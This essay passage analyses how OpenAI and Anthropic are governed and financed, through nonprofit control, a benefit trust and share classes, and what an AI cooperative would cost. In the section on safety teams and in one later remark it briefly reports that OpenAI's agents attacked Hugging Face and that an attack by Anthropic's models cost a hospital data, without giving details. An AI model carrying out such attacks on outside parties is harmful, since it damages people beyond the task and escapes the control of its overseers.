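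Share sales could make staff either more or less careful. Once an engineer has sold most of her stock and spread the money over other investments, she has less to lose from a delay. But just before a sale, she has a strong reason to avoid bad news. A worker-owned developer could reduce that pressure by holding sales on fixed dates, well away from major launches, and by barring anyone with a pending sale from voting on a release.

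## How nonprofit and trust control has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic

The directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI choose their own successors, and OpenAI's workers and users have no vote. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to fill most of the board seats, and its trustees also choose their own successors. Neither body answers to voting members, but both labs have tried to put people other than investors in charge of a company that needs enormous amounts of investors' money, as a member-owned developer would also have to do.

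### A nonprofit that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. That was far too little to train models on the scale its researchers wanted.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, which was 100 times for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

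On paper, this structure protected outsiders better than any cooperative would, because the directors had a legal duty to a mission that covered all of humanity and could overrule every investor.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

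On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

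On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back.

On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

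Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

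The directors had the legal power to make their decision, and no court overturned it. They gave way because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, held a license to its technology and was ready to hire its staff, so most of OpenAI could have moved to a company that the nonprofit did not control. The directors of a cooperative or an ordinary company would be just as vulnerable if one supplier could offer jobs to the whole staff.

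The directors also did little to win support. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that they had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in 2022. If so, their complaint did bear on safety, because directors cannot supervise tests and launches that managers don't tell them about. But she made these charges public six months too late to affect the outcome. A self-appointed board doesn't have to explain itself to any members, and in 2023 this left the directors without supporters.

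### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general who supervise charities in California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

In its October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the stock and the right to receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

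If the investors' caps had added up to $500 billion, the new arrangement would be better for the nonprofit as long as OpenAI's total payout stayed below about $676 billion. On a payout of $400 billion, for example, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule, but its 26 percent stake would bring it $104 billion. On a payout of $2 trillion, it would receive $520 billion from the stake, instead of $1.5 trillion under the old rule. The new arrangement is therefore worse for the nonprofit if AI produces the very large profits that the caps were meant to share, although its right to extra stock would make up part of the difference.

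Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation holds a special Class N share, which lets it choose almost the entire board. The Foundation could therefore sell its 26 percent stake and still control the company. The share also gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. Bracy belongs to a coalition that wants regulators to delay OpenAI's stock market listing until the company discloses more about these arrangements.

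The attorneys general of California and Delaware both attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists three concessions: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, confirms the Foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the company. It also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms, including that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would not sit on the company's board.

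These conditions are stricter than a public benefit corporation's general duty to balance its mission against profit. They also came from outside the nonprofit, whose directors had been willing to give up control until two elected officials objected.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who served only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed Christiano in September 2026, less than two months before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the company, OpenAI thereby met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

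That verdict seems fair. If the Safety and Security Committee wanted to delay a model and the company's managers appealed to the Foundation's board, nine of the 11 people hearing the appeal would also have a duty to the company's shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the final settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

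Some OpenAI directors own shares in companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. According to the *Report Card*, Altman owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI needs chips, so the contract may have been a good one, but independent directors would have been better placed to judge it.

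The *Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It says in its summary that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the recapitalization, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. The closure of the Preparedness team in 2026 is more damaging, because it came just before OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general is investigating the attack.

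OpenAI describes the structure differently. When board chair Taylor announced the recapitalization, he argued that the Foundation would remain in control and would have more money for its mission as the company became more valuable. The Foundation began by committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger safety laws, including independent audits.

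A drawback of Taylor's argument is that the Foundation's charitable work gives even a selfless director a reason to oppose delaying a launch for safety. Bracy mentions a possible valuation of $1 trillion, at which the Foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion. If a safety delay then reduced the share price by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose $26 billion, more than its entire initial commitment.

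A listing would make that cost visible every day. OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork for one by July 2026, according to Bracy.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 they announced a different way to keep investors from taking over, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust gains nothing when the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic also wants each trustee to be "financially disinterested", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

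Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. She therefore gets advance notice of people who may soon oversee her, but this notice does not give her the power to veto them.

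The trust has five seats. Its four current members are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. None of them made their name in AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. His move may have been proper, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid offending its managers.

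The trust's right to elect directors grew over time, and since February 2026 it has covered four of the seven seats. The trustees have not always used it fully. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on October 7. For those five months, the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's four seats also has an additional approval requirement, and without that seat the trust has no majority.

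*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the managers and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a highly capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could also block major decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

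It is also hard to tell how easily others could remove the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not publish how large the majority had to be. Before the public offering, the company's charter did not let anyone convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's agreement. The anonymous writer "loops" concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must therefore lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.

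In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that under the new structure the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which gives them a vote on a few specified matters but no money. This is the closest either lab comes to a membership vote. Employees could protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders against it, or they could help the founders overrule it. Many of them also own ordinary stock that a long delay could make less valuable.

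### After the public offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares its underwriters had an option to buy. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $117 billion after costs.

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders now hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, however many Anthropic issues. The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

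| Holder | Directors it can choose | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nearly all of OpenAI's directors | 26 percent |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of Anthropic's seven | None |
| Anthropic's founders, through Class F | Three of Anthropic's seven | None from this share |
| Anthropic's ordinary shareholders | None, if the founders agree | In proportion to their shares |
| Amazon and Google, in Anthropic | None | 14.6 and 13.4 percent |
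| Users of either lab's models | None | None |

Four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share lapses once the number of founders in the joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. With only three founders left, two people could therefore control the general vote. After the share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow down anyone who buys up the stock and tries to replace the board.

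The arrangement protects Anthropic well against capture by investors. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, but their stock is nonvoting, and no investor can assemble a majority. It protects much less well against mistakes by insiders. If the founders pursue a dangerous project, the trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors four to three, but only if the trustees have filled all their seats and chosen people willing to resist. If both groups are wrong, outsiders have no formal way to step in.

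Suppliers may also have influence that does not come from votes. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and notes that several suppliers also own stock and have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. He adds that having these rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### Shares for the public

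Both labs have set aside stock for public purposes. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund can give to charities and may directly help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. Each Anthropic founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock in the company.

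The fund's shares have no votes, so a person who lost a job to Anthropic's models might receive money from the fund but would have no say in what the company released next. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger stake, 26 percent, comes with control, but the public does not elect the directors who exercise it. Anthropic's approach could work well for compensating people for harm. It would do little to prevent the harm, since the fund has no power over releases and the company has already given up the shares.

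The founders' pledge could make them somewhat more cautious. A founder with 240 million shares has about $20 billion at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion. A 20 percent fall in the share price would then cost that founder $800 million instead of $4 billion, although the charities they support would bear most of the rest. Because of the Class F share, founders keep their votes when they give away stock.

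### Does financial interest always win?

The most direct criticism of both structures comes from *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. The report compares Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with Anthropic and with OpenAI in its successive legal forms. Lévesque examines whether each company's structure has affected its conduct. She concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", because the cost of training and running AI forces them to keep raising money.

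Her comparison uses the companies' behavior rather than their charters, and OpenAI's changes of structure let her compare the same company under different forms. But three companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from their other differences. Alphabet, the most conventional of the three, can pay for much of its AI research out of advertising profits, so it depends least on new investors. That could hide a benefit of the unusual structures. OpenAI's structure also changed as its models became more expensive, so it is hard to tell which change altered its behavior.

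The word "any" is too strong as a claim about the companies. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, when it could have been early to market. In 2026 it refused military contract terms that OpenAI and Google were reportedly willing to discuss. Both labs paused some training that year. A company may expect caution to benefit it later by improving its reputation, but these decisions put the companies at an immediate disadvantage.

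However, none of these episodes shows that the trust or the nonprofit restrained anyone. Anthropic delayed Claude before the trust existed, and its managers refused the military's terms. OpenAI announced its pauses as company decisions. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The dismissal of Altman, which was reversed in less than five days, remains the only clear case in which either body overruled the managers on something important.

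The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its rules. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping would not help if less careful rivals carried on. Mowshowitz similarly reads its October filing as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. The argument may be right, but U.S. Central also loosened its limits on mortgage securities when those limits became a competitive disadvantage.

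So Lévesque's conclusion fits the controlling bodies better than the companies. The evidence is incomplete even for those bodies, because a trustee's private objection would leave no public record. Managers might also drop a plan because they expected the trust to oppose it.

### Speed, risk, capture and accountability

Managers at both labs can act quickly. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. Anthropic's trustees would take longer to intervene, since they would have to learn of a problem, persuade or replace their directors, and wait for the board to instruct the managers. A dangerous launch could easily be over by then. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker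 that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releases.

Anthropic's appetite for risk is harder to judge. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, or $194 million a day, while its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day. With commitments that large, delaying a model soon becomes a financial problem. But the $117 billion from the offering would cover them at that rate for about 20 months, so selling shares also gave Anthropic more room to wait. The law largely leaves the decision about whether to delay to its directors. Experts told the Associated Press that a public benefit corporation has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is helping society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

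Anthropic's structure looks more resistant to capture than OpenAI's, mainly because its trustees do not sit on the company's board and the trust owns no stock that could lose value from a delay. But it has not faced a test like November 2023, and OpenAI's nonprofit also looked strong until its directors tried to use their power. If the directors the trust appointed dismissed Dario Amodei, most of the staff might follow him to a competitor.

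Accountability is poor at both labs, but OpenAI's charity status helps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate the Foundation and take it to court if it neglects its mission. Both are elected, so voters in those states have an indirect say over OpenAI that people elsewhere lack. No comparable supervisor is known to have intervened with Anthropic's trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. Before the listing, they needed 2 percent of the stock, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. Now they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A hospital that lost data in an attack by one of Anthropic's models could not sue on these grounds unless it owned that much.

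Going public has also forced Anthropic to disclose in its filings the rules of the founders' share and the size of its commitments, which outsiders previously had to piece together from leaks and state records.

### What voting members could repair

Giving members a vote could fix the problem that both bodies choose themselves. Members could refuse to renew a trustee who had left board seats empty, forbid trustees from taking jobs at the company for several years, and limit how many of OpenAI's directors could sit on both boards. An elected board would also have more reason to publish its trust agreement and to explain decisions like Altman's dismissal. The directors who dismissed him would have had some support if members had accepted their explanation.

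Member voting would not have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving. If employees had been the members, they would have brought Altman back even sooner, since more than nine in ten signed the letter calling for his return. ChatGPT's users might have done the same as members, because they wanted a service that worked and knew nothing of the directors' complaints. Elections also would not provide the money for computing, so members who could not supply it themselves would have to deal with the same investors and suppliers as the trustees do.

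Letting members elect trustees could make harm to outsiders more likely. An elected trustee who supports a costly delay to protect people who have never used the product may lose the next vote to a candidate who promises earlier releases, a risk that an unelected trustee does not face. Mutual thrifts stayed safe partly because their managers did not have to please anyone quickly. One compromise would be to let members confirm and remove trustees but not instruct them, and to require outside consent for any change to the mission. Trustees could then keep their seats after a single unpopular decision, but members could remove them for years of neglect.

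A developer of any form could guard against a repeat of November 2023 through its contracts. It could buy computing power from several suppliers and refuse to license its models to any of them. The staff could still resign, but they would have to start again without the models they had built.

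## What cooperative and nonprofit model builders have achieved, and what a frontier model costs

Several organizations without investor owners have built AI models, though with far less money than a frontier developer spends. The best known include a European cooperative, a volunteer research project, an American nonprofit and a group of Swiss public institutions. The table gives the size of their largest models in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

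| | Who decides | Main funding | Largest model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | Members' general meeting and a board | €10.6 million in EU grants, then users' fees | Specialized models for reading documents |
| BigScience | Volunteer working groups | French public computing time worth about €3 million | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters (2022) |
| Allen Institute for AI | A board of directors | Paul Allen's fortune, public grants and Nvidia | Olmo 3, 32 billion (2025) |
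| Apertus | Two universities and a supercomputing center | Swiss public money | Apertus, 70 billion (2025) |

### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus, which turns images of historical documents into text. Universities developed Transkribus with EU grants (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, 2025). When the grants ran out in 2019, it could read handwriting with fewer than 5 percent of characters wrong, and its developers founded READ-COOP to keep it going. According to InovaCoop, a Brazilian website on cooperative innovation, the cooperative had 271 members in 37 countries and more than 500,000 registered users by February 2026, or about one owner for every 1,800 users.

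READ-COOP's members are mostly universities, archives, libraries and individual researchers. They buy shares, vote at an annual assembly and get discounts and free credits, and the cooperative reinvests its profits. Terras and colleagues, most of whom sit on its board, report that members are satisfied and attend meetings more than is usual in cooperatives. One of the article's two peer reviewers did not approve it. Terras and colleagues concede that READ-COOP may be an outlier, because public grants funded it at the stage when most technology cooperatives cannot find money.

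READ-COOP is far from the frontier because its work does not require a frontier model. An archive that wants to search a parish register does not need a model that can write software. But general-purpose models have begun to read old handwriting too, so even a cooperative with modest aims can lose customers to frontier companies. READ-COOP's board opened its 2026 user conference with a session, *State of Transkribus*, on how Transkribus should respond.

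### Open models built with public money

BigScience came closest to the frontier, at least in size. The company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers on the project in 2021 and 2022. Their model, BLOOM, was slightly larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and covered 46 human languages. It was generally weaker than the best commercial models of its time, partly because the volunteers trained it on only about two tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. DeepMind recommended about 20 in research published the month training began.

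BigScience ended soon after it released BLOOM, and nobody had the money or the duty to build a successor on the same scale. BLOOM's license forbids various harmful uses, but anyone can download the model, so BigScience could not have withdrawn it if it had turned out to be dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a project that needed €3 million in 2022 would need about €100 million in 2026 to stay as close to the frontier.

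The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, has lasted longer because it had a rich founder, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who set it up in Seattle in 2014. It publishes its Olmo models along with their training data and code. In August 2025 the U.S. National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to Ai2's work on open models. Anthropic spent that much on computing roughly every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Ai2 has also adapted a much larger model that Meta had already trained, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch.

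EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of just 17 people. The team's aims included good coverage of small languages and respect for website owners' wishes. It therefore left out text from sites that had opted out of AI training, even text it had collected before the owner objected.

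A formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for other models gives an idea of what Apertus would have cost on rented chips:

cost = *C* / (*F* × *u* × 3,600) × *p*

Here *C* is the number of calculations in the training run, *F* is the maximum a chip can do per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and *p* is the rent per chip per hour. By a standard rule of thumb, *C* is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, *C* is 6.3 × 10²⁴. Each chip can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If the chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of that and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run costs between $8 million and $35 million. The same method gives about $3 million for Olmo 3.

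A rough comparison with commercial models of similar ability puts Olmo 3 and Apertus two or three years behind the frontier in late 2026, and BLOOM about six. Lack of money for computing explains most of the gap. Talent matters less than one might expect, since 17 people led the work on a competent model. But frontier developers pay far more for researchers, and staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the leading models that Epoch AI studied. Apertus is also behind partly because its team gave up useful training data on principle.

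Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, help show the effect of money. In one year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. That is far less than the American leaders spent but several times what Ai2's new grant provides annually, and with it they built models much closer to the frontier than Ai2's. MiniMax may have had another advantage, because Anthropic accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude.

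### What the frontier costs

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. That figure excludes the experiments, artificial training data and never-released models that a developer pays for before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. At those proportions, a developer whose final run costs $500 million would spend between $2 billion and $5 billion on total research computing.

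Serving customers takes many more chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI converts this to about $8.5 billion a year by spreading the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and adding a normal return for whoever financed it. If the chips became obsolete after three years, the annual cost would rise to about $13 billion. A cooperative could rent this capacity instead of buying it, but the owner would want a long contract and some assurance that the cooperative could pay.

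### Bills that customers pay and money needed in advance

Anthropic's accounts suggest that running a frontier developer no longer requires a large subsidy from investors. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research firm's profile of the company. Customers therefore covered about 96 percent of its operating costs, which included research on new models. (Its reported net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash.)

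A cooperative with the same customers as Anthropic could pay most of its bills from their fees. It would have one extra expense, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, and a cooperative without tradable shares would probably have to replace that stock with cash. Anthropic's third-quarter results imply stock pay of roughly $1 billion.

The need for money in advance is the harder problem. About half of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due before 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise, with contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for computers nobody was using.

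Anthropic accepts this risk because waiting is expensive too. Computing that it buys at short notice costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The short-term contracts were the main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter. A cooperative that could not make long commitments would always have to pay the higher price.

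Anthropic has kept most of its investors' money in reserve. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the public offering and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion. That is $100 for each member of a cooperative of 100 million. But $10 billion alone might not have been enough, since suppliers were probably willing to sign such large contracts partly because of the other $131 billion.

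Members could supply some of that assurance without paying in advance. If 50 million people each signed a five-year contract at $20 a month, they would promise the cooperative $60 billion, more than four times what customers had promised Anthropic. TVO's owners make a similar promise to pay for its reactors. But TVO collects from a few large companies, whereas a cooperative could hardly sue millions of households that stopped paying. Members who could not leave would also lose their simplest way to punish bad management.

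### What each member would pay

A cooperative with 100 million members would need $1,170 from each to match the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026. A single one-gigawatt data center would cost each member $380.

Equal contributions are unrealistic, though, because many people who use AI have little money to spare. If 90 million members could afford only $100 each, the other 10 million would have to contribute $10,800 each to reach the same total. Cooperatives usually give each member one vote, so the smaller contributors could outvote the larger ones nine to one on how to spend the money. Few people would invest on those terms, and giving larger contributors more votes would recreate the shareholder company that the cooperative was meant to replace.

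Monthly fees are more promising. Fifty million members paying $20 a month would bring in $12 billion a year. Anthropic already has a similar customer base. About 40 million customers each spent less than $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they provided 26 percent of its revenue, or about $9.2 billion. That is an average of $19 a month each.

The other 74 percent came from about 11,900 large customers, and a cooperative would have to decide how much voting power to give them. If each member had one vote, these customers would pay most of the bills but hold only 0.03 percent of the votes. Allocating votes by spending would give them control of the cooperative, leaving ordinary users with little more influence than they have over Anthropic now.

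Without large customers, the cooperative would soon fall behind. Its $12 billion a year comes to $3 billion a quarter, while Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third. Even if the cooperative spent its whole budget on computing, it would spend slightly less than Anthropic did in that first quarter. That budget would still be far larger than any nonprofit model builder has had.

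### Ways to raise the rest

The labs cannot pay for their plans out of profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's case that lack of finance was unlikely to hold back growth in computing soon. Anthropic, which investors valued at nearly $1 trillion, could sell shares. A cooperative has to raise money in other ways, and each source changes who bears the losses or who has influence.

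Retained surplus is the safest source of capital for members' control because no outsider provides it, but it accumulates slowly. A cooperative that kept a quarter of its $12 billion in annual fees would need almost 13 years to save $38 billion for one data center. It would also face the horizon problem, because current members would pay for equipment that mostly benefits later ones.

Bonds sold to members would bring in money sooner. At 6 percent interest, borrowing $117 billion would cost $7 billion a year, more than half of the fees in the example. Members who lend to the cooperative gain nothing extra if a gamble succeeds and may lose their savings if it fails, so they have a reason to vote against risks to its survival. But interest would also be due during a safety pause. A six-month pause would cost $3.5 billion in interest alone, which would give the same members a reason to vote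 for an early launch.

Cooperative banks have long lent to farms and rural utilities, but a $117 billion loan would be too large for them. European rules generally limit a bank's exposure to one client to 25 percent of its core capital, so a bank with $50 billion of core capital could lend at most $12.5 billion. The loan would require ten banks of that size, and only a handful of cooperative banks in the world are that big. The lenders would also want conditions, such as a minimum level of cash or revenue. If a delayed launch caused the developer to breach one of these, the banks could demand repayment, and the developer's managers would have to negotiate with them about safety.

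Investors will sometimes buy shares without votes. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $26 billion of nonvoting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This is encouraging for a cooperative, but most of the buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing, so they had more to gain than dividends. According to Zinner, Google and AMD were also partly replacing $12.5 billion of financing that they had already promised. The shares generally turn into voting stock when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a cooperative would have to rule out that conversion.

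Outside shareholders would have reason to distrust a cooperative, because its members could vote to cut the prices they pay at the expense of dividends. If the cooperative could make a profit of $10 billion a year, members could cut their prices by $8 billion and leave only $2 billion for dividends. Investors would ask for a guaranteed payment or a veto over prices, and might also ask for a veto over long delays. The building society Nationwide found a compromise in 2013. It raised £550 million, less than a hundredth of what an AI cooperative would need, by selling shares that pay a limited return and give each holder one vote, however many shares they own.

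Suppliers may lend too. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Broadcom had offered Anthropic up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. These companies want to sell equipment, so they might lend to a cooperative on similar terms if it had enough customers. The cooperative would then depend on them as OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023.

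A government guarantee could make this borrowing cheaper by moving the risk of failure to taxpayers, as federal guarantees did for the cooperatives that invested in nuclear plants. In return, the government could require outside tests before each release. But a government that had guaranteed $100 billion of loans would lose money whenever a safety problem kept a product off the market, so the ministry that managed the guarantee should have no say over the tests.

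Public grants are the best source of funding for members because they do not have to be repaid. Terras and colleagues recommend placing AI systems that governments have already paid to develop in cooperatives. A state could finance the training of a model like Apertus and then hand the model to its users. The users would then have to pay for its successors, and a frontier model needs a successor within months.

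### Does a cooperative have to be at the frontier?

People who think a careful developer must keep up argue that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models. A cooperative that is a year behind cannot study those models from the inside before they go on sale, or delay their release. Governments may also pay less attention to its advice. Anthropic bases its whole strategy on a version of this argument. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to automate AI development. A cooperative that joined the race would face the same pressure, and its members' votes would not reduce it.

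The opposing argument is that most developers are followers, which can do harm too. A company that learns from the leaders can skip many of their failed experiments, so dangerous abilities may become cheap to reproduce soon after they first appear. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this, since MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not. If followers can catch up cheaply, a cooperative's decision to withhold a model would protect outsiders only when no other follower offered a similar one. The cooperative could do more good by being a safe choice for hospitals and schools that do not need the newest model.

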